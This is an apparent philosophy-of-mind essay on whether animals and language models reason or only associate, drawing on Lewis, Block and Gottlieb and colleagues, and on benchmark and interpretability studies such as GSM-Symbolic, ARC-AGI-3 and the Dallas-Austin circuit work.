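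The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes related evidence about attitudes. People who read about a man who broke into a building and seemed to ransack it formed a bad opinion of him. When they learned that he had gone in to save people from a fire, their opinion changed at once, even on indirect tests that many psychologists had thought measured associations. A mere association should have taken many more experiences to change.

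Other responses persist despite information like this. The same encyclopedia gives the example of someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and later learns that the fish contained poison. They know that lutefisk itself didn't make them ill, but the smell still makes them feel sick.

An experiment Pierre Perruchet published in 1985 is also hard for Mitchell and his colleagues to explain. A puff of air to the eye followed a tone on half the trials. After several puffs in a row, people expected the next one less, as a gambler may expect tails after a run of heads. Yet they were more likely to blink at the tone. If their expectations had controlled the blinking, they should have blinked less. Mitchell and his colleagues are probably right that a good deal of human conditioning involves reasoning, but this result makes it hard to believe that all of it does. Either way,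 training someone by repeated pairings doesn't guarantee that they learn only an association.

### Causes and reasons

C. S. Lewis made a broader argument in *Miracles* (1947), that we can't trust a thought if irrational causes of any kind fully explain it. If a fever alone makes a farmhand believe that the bull is loose, we don't treat his belief as evidence about the bull. Lewis applied this to naturalism, the view that nature is all there is. If naturalism is true, he argued, irrational causes fully explain every thought, including belief in naturalism, so naturalists have no reason to believe their own theory.

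The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied at a meeting of the Oxford Socratic Club in 1948 that Lewis had confused irrational causes with merely *non-rational* ones. Fever and prejudice are irrational causes, and we have good reason to distrust the beliefs they produce. Signals between brain cells are non-rational causes, but that is no reason to think the resulting belief is false or badly supported.

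She also argued that a causal explanation and a justification answer different questions. We might ask how the farmhand came to believe the cows are due, or whether his grounds support that conclusion. A complete answer to the causal question wouldn't weaken his grounds. We can check a proof without knowing anything about its author's brain.

Anscombe's reply defends the proof, but it doesn't show that the person who wrote it had reasoned, since they might have copied it. Lewis took up this problem when he rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. He now spoke of non-rational causes, and he distinguished two meanings of "because". We can say that Grandfather is ill *because* he ate lobster, which gives the cause of his illness. We can also say that he must be ill *because* he isn't up yet, which gives our ground for thinking he is ill, though staying in bed didn't make him ill.

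Lewis argued that in real reasoning, the ground for a belief must also help to cause it, since a ground may exist without anyone noticing it. He thought a ground could do this only if the thinker *sees* that it is a ground, which is close to Boghossian's taking condition. For Lewis, someone who expects fire on seeing smoke out of habit, because the two have always gone together, is not yet making an inference. He thought reasoning begins with the thought that things so regularly found together are probably connected.

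Anscombe later wrote that the new version of Lewis's argument was open to much criticism but came closer to the real depth of the problem. Her objection does not refute the requirement that the ground help to produce the belief. That requirement explains why the farmhand's fever counts against him, since he would have believed that the bull was loose whatever he had seen in the yard. Lewis's case against naturalism needs the further premise that no physical process could also be the seeing of a ground. The network example casts some doubt on this premise because a physical process can at least follow a rule of inference, although a pocket calculator does that too and doesn't seem to see anything.

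### Block's machine

So far, a lower explanation, such as association, has often turned out to be compatible with reasoning. But behaviour can also look like reasoning and come from something much cruder. Morgan illustrated this in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* with a thinking chronometer that studies other clocks without being able to open them. It would probably assume that they all had a mainspring like its own, and would be wrong about the kitchen clock, which runs on weights and a pendulum.

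In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation of limited length. Its designers have written out every sensible conversation that fits within the limit. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. It could seem witty and well informed, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the people who wrote its replies had done all the thinking.

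The table would be enormous. If the judge can choose from a million remarks at each turn, there are (10⁶)¹⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of remarks over ten turns, and each needs its own entry. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so even a table that used one atom per entry would need about ten billion Earths.

Nobody could build this machine, but Block only needed it to be possible in principle, because he was attacking the idea that being intelligent simply *means* behaving in a certain way. Its size does matter if we use behaviour as evidence. Stuart Shieber has argued that because no such table could fit in the universe, a sufficiently long and varied conversation can be good evidence that a machine isn't just looking up its replies.

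Small tests don't offer the same protection. In the task with four cups, an animal could choose correctly using a table of only four entries, one for each cup the experimenter might show to be empty. If the cow dog's situation varied in ten ways, each with two possibilities, a complete table would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, entries. That is a lot for a dog to learn, but a computer could easily store them all.

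Stored answers can also be part of reasoning. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper remembers that seven sixes are 42, but still has to work out that the total is 1,692. Block's machine is different because it stores the whole reply to the whole conversation. Its designers could change the entry that gives 9.30 as the end of milking without changing any of its other replies. But if a farmhand came to believe that milking takes forty minutes instead of fifty, he would change his answers about when it will end, when he can have supper and when to start the next job.

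### Which mechanisms defeat a claim of reasoning

An explanation rules out reasoning if it shows that the premises, or their relation to the conclusion, made no difference to the result. Describing the parts of the process, or how the animal or machine acquired them, is not enough.

| Explanation of the act | Does it defeat the claim? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons or weighted connections pass on signals | No | This would also be true of a reasoner |
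| Repeated experience taught the animal what it knows | No | It may still use that knowledge to reach a new conclusion |
| A cue triggers the act, whatever else the animal knows | Yes | What it knows about the cows plays no part |
| A stored reply answers the whole question | Yes | Nothing in the process connects the premises to the reply |
| A wish or a fever would have produced the belief anyway | Yes | The evidence makes no difference |
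| The animal judges the case by its similarity to earlier ones | Disputed | Buckner counts this as inference, but stricter accounts don't |

Even if explaining an act by association rules out reasoning, it does so only for that act. A farmhand who goes out from habit one evening can still reason about the cows on another. The association must also be what actually produced the act. Morgan had watched his terrier stumble on the gate trick and then take weeks to perfect it. A critic who only imagines such a history for someone else's dog has described how the dog could have acted without reasoning, and still has to find out whether it did.

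## Do language models only associate?

A language model can correctly answer a question about what time milking ends. Some philosophers deny that the model does any thinking when it answers. Others allow that it may think, but only by association, as people think of pepper when they hear "salt".

### An argument that models don't think

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that thinkers are by nature rational. They say that if ChatGPT thinks, it isn't rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence, and they conclude that it doesn't think.

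Gottlieb and colleagues explain that a thinker is rational, in the sense used here, if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if its premises entail or at least support its conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang accept that people make systematic mistakes, and claim only that thinkers are mostly rational. But if something never responded correctly to its evidence, they would rather say that it wasn't a thinker than that it was an extraordinarily bad one.

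They think a language model would be in this position because its premises could only be about words. If it started from the fact that "9.30" often follows questions like this one and concluded that milking ends at 9.30, it would be confusing words with the things they stand for. If its conclusion were about words, the inference might be correct, but the model would be thinking only about text, not about cows.

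This part of the argument is doubtful. What people write is evidence about the world if they mostly tell the truth. A visitor who knows nothing about farming could learn when milking ends from reliable notices in the village. Even if a model has learned only from text, its internal states need not represent only text, just as the cow dog that the farmer trained with praise doesn't necessarily think only about praise.

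Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the other premise, that thinkers must be rational. They argue that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil never made one. The argument is meant to hold whether inference requires taking the premises to support the conclusion, following a built-in rule, or judging by similarity. If it is right, a model that reasons badly is still reasoning, and therefore thinking.

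A single bad inference is still an inference, but Stoljar and Zhang had in mind something that gets every inference wrong. Similarly, a page with no correctly spelt words may not be writing, even though a single misspelt word is still a word. We need some reason to think a model's steps are inferences before we call them bad ones.

Gottlieb and colleagues claim that if language models think, they probably think only by association. Someone who thinks of pepper on hearing "salt" has reasoned neither well nor badly, and Gottlieb and colleagues call such a step *arational*. They see no reason why a mind couldn't consist entirely of these steps. They assume for the sake of argument that a model has states that represent the world, and ask what kind of step leads from one state to the next. They accept that a network of weighted connections could carry out inferences, so they don't argue that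 a model's steps must be associative because it is such a network.

### The lutefisk test

The test comes from a case in which someone falls ill after eating poisoned lutefisk. When they learn about the poison, they stop believing that lutefisk itself makes them ill, but it still makes them feel nauseous.

The nausea might fade through extinction if the person smelled lutefisk many times without being sick. It might also fade through *counterconditioning*, which pairs something with an experience of the opposite value. For example, friends could serve lutefisk at a series of very enjoyable dinners. Counterconditioning can also turn something attractive into something unpleasant, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard.

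According to Gottlieb and colleagues, a step in thought is probably associative if extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it and giving reasons can't. The word "directly" excludes interventions such as brain surgery, which could destroy an inference as easily as an association. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine electrodes that make a person think of food whenever the person tries to solve an equation. The electrodes would change what the person thinks, but wouldn't reveal how the person had solved equations before.

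The test for association depends on reasons failing to change a response, because extinction can change inferences too. A farmhand who has concluded that the cows come home at sunset will probably change his mind if they fail to appear for five evenings, and he should, because their absence is good evidence that they have stopped coming.

### Four ways to change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues consider four ways of changing what a trained model does.

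The first is *continued pre-training*, which means training the model on more text. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. Given "sleep", the model continues with "furiously". Its developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", and eventually the model continues with "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues call this extinction, because "sleep" kept appearing without "furiously".

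The comparison is reasonable, but the change would also make sense if the model had been drawing conclusions about text, because thousands of sentences in which "furiously" doesn't follow "sleep" are strong evidence that it usually doesn't.

The second way is *fine-tuning*, further training for a particular purpose. Suppose a model has learned from internet forums to reply "that's a stupid question". The reply gets low scores from people, or from a second model trained on people's judgements, and the training program adjusts the connections until the model stops producing it. Gottlieb and colleagues regard this as counterconditioning, with the low score as the unpleasant experience. They mean that the score discourages the reply as a shock discourages a dog, not that the model feels anything.

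Two learners can get the same kind of feedback and learn different things from it. Suppose a teacher marks two pupils' long division with only ticks and crosses. One pupil memorises the answers to the sums on the sheet, while the other works out the method. The teacher can tell them apart only by setting new sums. Similarly, we can't tell just from how a language model was trained whether it has memorised answers or learned a method.

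The third way is to adjust a setting such as *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of the next word. The model scores each candidate word, and the software makes that word's probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 0.

| Temperature | Chance of the higher-scoring word | Chance of the other |
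|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the higher-scoring word. Changing the temperature affects every answer and doesn't target any particular step. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this change to the electrodes, and it does seem irrelevant to whether the model infers or associates.

The fourth method is to chat with the model. If a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas and the user replies that Baltimore isn't in Texas, the model may correct itself. The user seems to have changed the model's answer by giving it a reason. The first two methods would work on inferences as well as associations, so the case for association depends on whether the model is really responding to the reason.

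### Can a message give a model a reason?

Gottlieb and colleagues admit that conversations with a model are the hardest case for their view. A model can pick up a pattern from examples in the conversation, which is called *in-context learning*. If the user writes that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4, the model answers 9, which fits the rule y = 2x + 1. The researchers grant that this seems to be real learning and that it doesn't look much like associative learning.

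They may concede too much, because 3, 5, 7, 9 is also the list of odd numbers, which must have appeared many times in the model's training data. A better test would be to ask what goes with 10, since continuing the list still gives 9 but the rule gives 21.

Gottlieb and colleagues' main argument is that chatting doesn't change the model's connection strengths, or *weights*, so they find it odd to say that chatting changes the model at all. They also distinguish a *normative* reason, which counts in favour of something, from a *motivating* reason, which the thinker actually acts on. That vegetables are healthy is a normative reason to eat them, but someone may eat them only to please their parents. Similarly, the fact that Baltimore isn't in Texas is a normative reason to withdraw the answer. They argue that it can be the model's motivating reason only if the model believes it. The model's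 beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, which the conversation doesn't change, so the model can't acquire the belief by chatting.

Philosophers disagree about whether motivating reasons are psychological states such as beliefs (Donald Davidson), propositions (Maria Alvarez) or facts (Jonathan Dancy). Gottlieb and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because on all three views the thinker must at least believe the relevant proposition.

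The weak point is the claim that a new belief requires new weights. This is true of lasting beliefs, such as a farmhand's belief that cows eat grass, which he has even when he is asleep. But Gottlieb and colleagues also count passing judgements as thoughts. A network's internal activity changes with every message even though its weights don't, so a passing judgement could consist in that activity. Otherwise, it is hard to see how a model with fixed weights could move from one thought to another, even by association.

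If a model repeats its mistake about Baltimore in the next conversation, that doesn't show that the correction wasn't a reason while the first conversation lasted. The model is in much the same position as a farmhand who can no longer form lasting memories. When his employer tells him that milking will start an hour early today, he works out that he should fetch the cows now. He will have forgotten by tomorrow and will have to be told again, but we would still say that he acted for a reason.

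Another difference is that the model's answer changes as soon as the message arrives, whereas the person with the lutefisk feels sick even while thinking about the poison.

Gottlieb and colleagues consider a less demanding proposal, that messages affect a model rationally by directing its attention. Language models have a mechanism called attention that determines how much each piece of text affects the processing of another. It is doubtful that this is attention in the ordinary sense. They also cite the philosopher Susanna Siegel, who holds that attention can be rational or irrational only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. For example, a recruiter might read only certain parts of a CV because of a conclusion drawn from a prejudice. On her view, we need to know whether a model infers before we can tell whether its attention is rational.

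That is a fair objection to the proposal, but their own argument needs the premise that reasons *can't* change a model's steps, and the objection leaves that premise unsupported. If nobody can tell whether a message works as a reason without first knowing whether the model infers, then nobody has shown that reasons fail, and the lutefisk test gives no result.

### Correcting a model about some cows

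A model that withdraws a claim after seeing a counterexample may be responding to the counterexample itself, or it may have learned that people usually back down when corrected. We could test this by comparing its responses to corrections that refute the claim and to corrections that sound the same but don't.

Suppose we give a model a list of cows with their colours and fields, and it concludes that every cow in the north field is brown. We then tell it that the list left out a white cow called Clover. The model should withdraw its conclusion if Clover is in the north field, but not if she is in the south field. In other conversations, the model concludes instead that every cow in the south field is brown.

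| The model's conclusion | Clover is in the north field | Clover is in the south field |
|---|---|---|
| Every cow in the north field is brown | Withdraw | Keep |
| Every cow in the south field is brown | Keep | Withdraw |

A model that backs down after any correction would be right in two of the four cases, and so would one that has merely linked the word "north" with backing down. To get all four right, a model has to respond according to whether Clover is in the field the conclusion is about. Getting all four right would be fair evidence that the new fact's relevance to the conclusion affected the model's response, especially if the model also succeeded with unfamiliar animals and places.

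Four right answers wouldn't prove that the model had inferred anything, since it could have learned each combination separately. Gottlieb and colleagues could also reply that Clover's field was only a normative reason, which caused the change without becoming the model's own. But we would normally credit a person who passed the same test with seeing why the correction mattered. If we withhold that credit from the model, we need a better justification than the fact that its weights are fixed.

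### Would people pass the lutefisk test?

The test gives sensible results for many human cases. It classifies nausea as associative, but not a belief that changes when the person holding it hears a good argument. It classifies human learning from repeated pairings as mixed, because telling people that a shock will follow a tone can change how much they sweat when they hear the tone, but the blinking in Perruchet's experiment went against what people expected.

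Some beliefs are harder to classify as associative or reasoned. A farmer who is certain that his neighbour stole a cow may explain away all evidence to the contrary, but he does have a belief about his neighbour and seems to draw conclusions from it. To avoid calling his thinking associative, we would have to say that reasons *could* change it if he weren't so stubborn. By that standard, a model's failure to respond to one reason would also show little about whether it only associates.

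The fixed weights cause a different problem. If a reason counts only when it leaves a lasting trace, the farmhand without lasting memory would be purely associative, even while he was working out when to fetch the cows. If no lasting trace is needed, a conversation may give a model reasons after all. We can't apply the test differently to the farmhand and the model merely because he has a brain.

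### Text that explains

Other critics focus on how models produce explanations. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may suppose it rained. Philosophers call this *abduction*, reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. A more careful person might compare rain with other explanations, such as a sprinkler, and accept the one that best fits everything else they know.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models produce text that looks like abduction (inferring the best explanation) without performing any. Human writing is full of explanations, and a model learns their patterns, such as what tends to follow "because". On their account, a model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because those words most often complete such a sentence in its training text. They think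 it can suggest a plausible explanation in the same way, but can't check whether the explanation is true.

This may adequately explain the answer about the Moon. It is less helpful for a question nobody has asked before, because such a question has no most common completion. The model has to get from its training texts to an answer, and "learned associations" doesn't explain how it does that.

Inferring something also doesn't require checking it. A farmhand who sees the wet lawn from his bed and supposes that it rained has made an inference, even if he goes back to sleep without checking. Floridi and colleagues add that a model trained only on astrology would give astrological answers. A person who had read only astrology would very likely do the same, but might still reason quite well from bad premises.

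### Reasoning, or inference in the statistical sense

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, would prefer researchers to stop using the word "reasoning" for what models do. Definitions of reasoning usually mention logical, systematic thinking, and he argues that nothing in a model's training requires it. He describes a model as a *Markov kernel*, a function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every piece that could come next, and he attributes any logic in the output to regularities in the training text.

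Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model keeps to logic, and a perfectly logical model would score zero on both. The first is how much the model's probabilities change when we alter the question in a way that makes no logical difference. Suppose a model gives the answer 9.30 a probability of 0.9 and 9.40 a probability of 0.1, and that after we change the farmer's name, the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. We add the sizes of the changes and halve the total, which gives (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The second is how far the model's probability for a conclusion falls short of 1 when the conclusion follows from the premises.

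These measures would be useful, but they don't support his conclusion that models don't reason. A program that checks proofs also fits his description, since it maps a text to an output and gives the correct verdict a probability of 1. So a Markov kernel can follow rules of logic. Although training doesn't require logic, a model might acquire a logical rule because the rule helps it predict text. And a score above zero can't rule out reasoning in models unless it also rules it out in people, whose judgements often change with the wording of a question.

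Højer would use "inference" instead. In statistics, the word means going from a sample to a generalisation, and in machine learning it usually means prediction. The term avoids suggesting that the model thinks, but it can confuse anyone who takes inference to mean drawing a conclusion because the premises support it. Engineers also call it inference whenever a trained model produces output, so "the model is performing inference" may mean only that the model is running.

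Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, says that language models are capable of *domain-general* reasoning, meaning that they regularly draw reasonably good conclusions about many subjects and combine information from several of them. In August 2024 he asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. Its answer was that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off, unless friction or an obstacle stopped it. This is sensible if the roll is lying on its side, but the answer doesn't cover the possibility that it is standing on its end.

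Rothschild contrasts real language models with an imaginary system that is fluent but foolish. When someone asks it why American states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical and roughly on topic, but useless. Real models do much better, so he argues that they have mastered more than language. He also argues that they can't be finding whole answers in their training text, since no amount of text could contain every question they can answer.

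His explanation is that language leaves out most of what doesn't matter. A sentence reporting a stolen bicycle takes a few hundred bits, whereas fifteen seconds of low-quality video of the theft takes about twelve million. A network that predicts text therefore has far fewer possibilities to handle than one that predicts video. That may explain why text is such good material for learning to draw conclusions, but it doesn't show whether a model draws them by rules, by association or in some other way.

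Rothschild doesn't try to settle that. He uses "drawing an inference" to mean only "spitting it out", whatever mental states the model has or lacks. His claim is compatible with that of Gottlieb and colleagues, because a model could give good answers about tables, cows and bicycles, and so reason in his sense, while association produced all of them. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a system can have an ability that involves inference without making the inference itself. On a common view, the visual system uses inference to work out the shapes of things from light reaching the eye, but a person who sees a cow in a field hasn't inferred that it is there.

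## What do unfamiliar problems and internal computation show about language models?

A language model that had only memorised its training text should do badly on problems the text doesn't contain. Researchers have tested this by altering familiar problems and inventing new ones. Some early results seemed to support memorisation as an explanation, but recent ones make it much weaker. A correct answer to a new problem doesn't show how the model reached it, so other researchers have studied the network's internal computation.

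### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. Developers have used it so widely to compare models that some of its questions may have ended up in training text. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and filled each one with 50 sets of names and numbers. The 5,000 new questions needed the same steps as the originals. They tested 25 models, showing them eight solved examples before each question.

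They also made some questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. In the longer version, the price falls to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and the customer gets 25% off any bill over $10, so an hour-long call costs $18.

Other questions included a clause that didn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

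| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. The results from changing the names and numbers in the problems are weak evidence for this. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, but the researchers concede that the difference is not statistically significant under the assumptions some critics prefer. GPT-4o did equally well on the original and new versions. It can't have been recalling the original answers, because the new numbers changed them, but it may have learned a fixed series of steps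 for each type of problem.

The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far more. The kiwi mistake resembles the one Spearman's weaker candidates made when they paired sharpness with *cut*. Phrases like "but five of them" often come before a subtraction, and that association may be why the models subtracted when the problem didn't require it.

A pupil might also subtract the small kiwis, assuming they wouldn't be in a school problem unless they mattered. But when the researchers showed Llama3-8b eight solved problems in which the right answer ignored such a clause, it did no better afterwards. In another question, o1-preview had to work out what Liam should pay *now* for school supplies, given that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. It subtracted 10 per cent and answered $261.90 instead of $291. That is hard to defend as a sensible reading of the question. The researchers didn't give the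 problems to children, so it is less clear how unusual these mistakes are.

### Long puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

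The researchers gave four puzzles to models that write long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They collected 25 answers from each model at each level of difficulty, and a simulator checked every move. They also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek without the long reasoning. Those versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both kinds got almost nothing right on the hardest.

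Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks nearly every time, but began to fail at about eight. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the tower didn't help.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen (2025) argued that the test was at fault. He credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. In one puzzle, actors and their agents had to cross a river, and no actor could be with someone else's agent unless their own was there too. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had given models these puzzles and marked them wrong for failing.

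Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short because the lists of moves were so long. When he asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he admits that he ran too few trials for a firm result. Their success is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because the program is a standard exercise for students and a model could have remembered it.

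The limit on length doesn't explain the first failures. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten pieces of text, so the 255 moves for eight disks need about 2,550, and the models had room for 64,000. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the tallest towers. They also reported that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40, long before a model could have run out of space.

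But a solver can fail this way without any breakdown in its reasoning. If it gets each move right with probability p, it gets a whole list of T moves right with probability pᵀ. Suppose p is 99 per cent, whatever the number of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a list with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The score collapses even though the solver is no worse at any single move. This would also explain why being given the method didn't help, since a person who knows the method can still slip while writing out 255 moves without a board. Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 still failed when they removed chance by setting the temperature to zero. But even at that setting, a model makes a mistake whenever its highest-scoring move is wrong. The shrinking amount of reasoning is harder to explain by accumulated slips,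 and may mean that the models were cutting their attempts short.

The length of a puzzle's solution is a poor guide to how much thought it needs. Later experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi and river crossings. The model had to give only a few tower moves at a time, so it never had to write a long list, but it still began to fail at about eight disks. When tested only on solvable river crossings, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. That takes almost 200 trips, but one simple routine is enough: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the next pair joins them. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of trips work.

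*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that handles more than a million steps, about as many as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle needs with 20 disks. Its designers gave each run of a model only one move to work out, had several runs vote on each move, and discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable. Models can evidently make single moves reliably enough for voting to remove the mistakes. But the designers divided up the task themselves, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could have organised it alone.

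### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses games made for the test rather than well-known puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and doesn't tell the player the rules or the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while the best model scored 0.37 per cent.

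That figure measures how efficiently the model played, not the share of games it solved. The score for each level is the number of actions a good human player needed divided by the number the model needed, with the result squared. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets 1 per cent. A player that stumbles on the answer by trying everything, as Thorndike's cats did, gets a low score.

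Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 per cent on another harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of losing them.

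Memory makes a great difference in a game whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, regards general settings like these as fair if anyone can use them and testers report them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses built for the test. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's makers knew and 0 per cent on one they didn't, so the makers had evidently done much of the thinking. That objection doesn't apply to Astra's score of 99.9 per cent, but its score of 62.7 per cent is fairer for comparison with models tested on the standard harness.

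Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Its score apparently depended more on what it could carry over from earlier moves than on how much it reasoned before the next one. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with such a harness.

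The games may be more familiar to newer models than to the first ones. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on his own private interactive puzzles. In a game built from common elements, the model stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have guessed them from games it already knew. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older Opus 4.8.

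An unseen game may share its rules with many familiar ones, so novelty is a matter of degree. This doesn't mean Opus 5's score comes from memory alone, since a person who has played many games also learns new ones faster.

### New mathematics

A problem that no mathematician has solved is new in a stronger sense, because no text contains the solution. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved several such problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines, in which removing any single line never splits the network. It holds that every such network has a set of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice.

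In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. A Lean proof is much better evidence than a company's announcement because checking it doesn't require trusting the model or the company. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, since a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass the check.

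If even a modest share of these results holds up, the model can't have been recalling whole answers. It would then meet James's standard for reasoning, which is coping with a really new situation, though its success doesn't show how it found the proof.

A model is very unlikely to find a long proof by stringing permitted steps together at random until the checker accepts the result. Such a search could prove something new without any grasp of why the proof worked, but with 100 possible steps at each of 20 points, it would have 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, sequences to try. Something must steer the model towards promising steps. It could be a general rule, a judgement that the problem resembles others where a step worked, or associations between kinds of problem and kinds of step. Mathematicians also rely on hunches of this sort, and then check whether each step follows.

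### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To find out which process a model uses, researchers can record what happens inside it. A language model processes text in a series of layers. It holds a long list of numbers for each piece of text, and each layer changes the list before the next layer uses it. Researchers can read the list at any point, or overwrite part of it and let the model continue.

The numbers are hard to interpret because no single number represents a concept such as Texas. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe them as combinations of *features*, patterns of activity that tend to appear with something recognisable, such as text about Texas. They then replace part of the original network with this second one to make a simplified *replacement model*, in which they can calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

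Finding a Texas feature doesn't prove that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the feature in the original model and see whether the answer changes too.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas. The model might have gone straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", since Dallas and Austin must often appear near each other in its training text. Or it might have first identified the state and then its capital.

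The researchers found features for Dallas that activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for the idea of a capital, promoted the answer "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with those that had been active when the model answered a similar question about Oakland, which is in California. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. With features for British Columbia, it answered "Victoria". These replacements should have made little difference if the model had been going straight from Dallas to Austin.

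This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step it never wrote down. The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, plausibly because the two names had appeared together. The same answer can come partly from this shortcut and partly from the route through Texas, so asking whether the model reasoned or associated may be too simple even for one sentence.

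Someone who favours association could describe the longer route as a chain, in which Dallas calls up Texas and Texas calls up Austin. The rat that stopped pressing its lever may have gone from lever to tone to shock in the same way. But Texas is also connected with Houston, cattle and many other things, so someone who describes the route as a chain must also explain why the model arrived at Austin. The features for "capital" help explain this. Swapping the state while leaving the rest of the question unchanged made the model answer with the new state's capital, so it seems to apply the same relation to different places. This is close to what Spearman called the eduction of correlates, as when a musician hears one note and sings the fifth above it.

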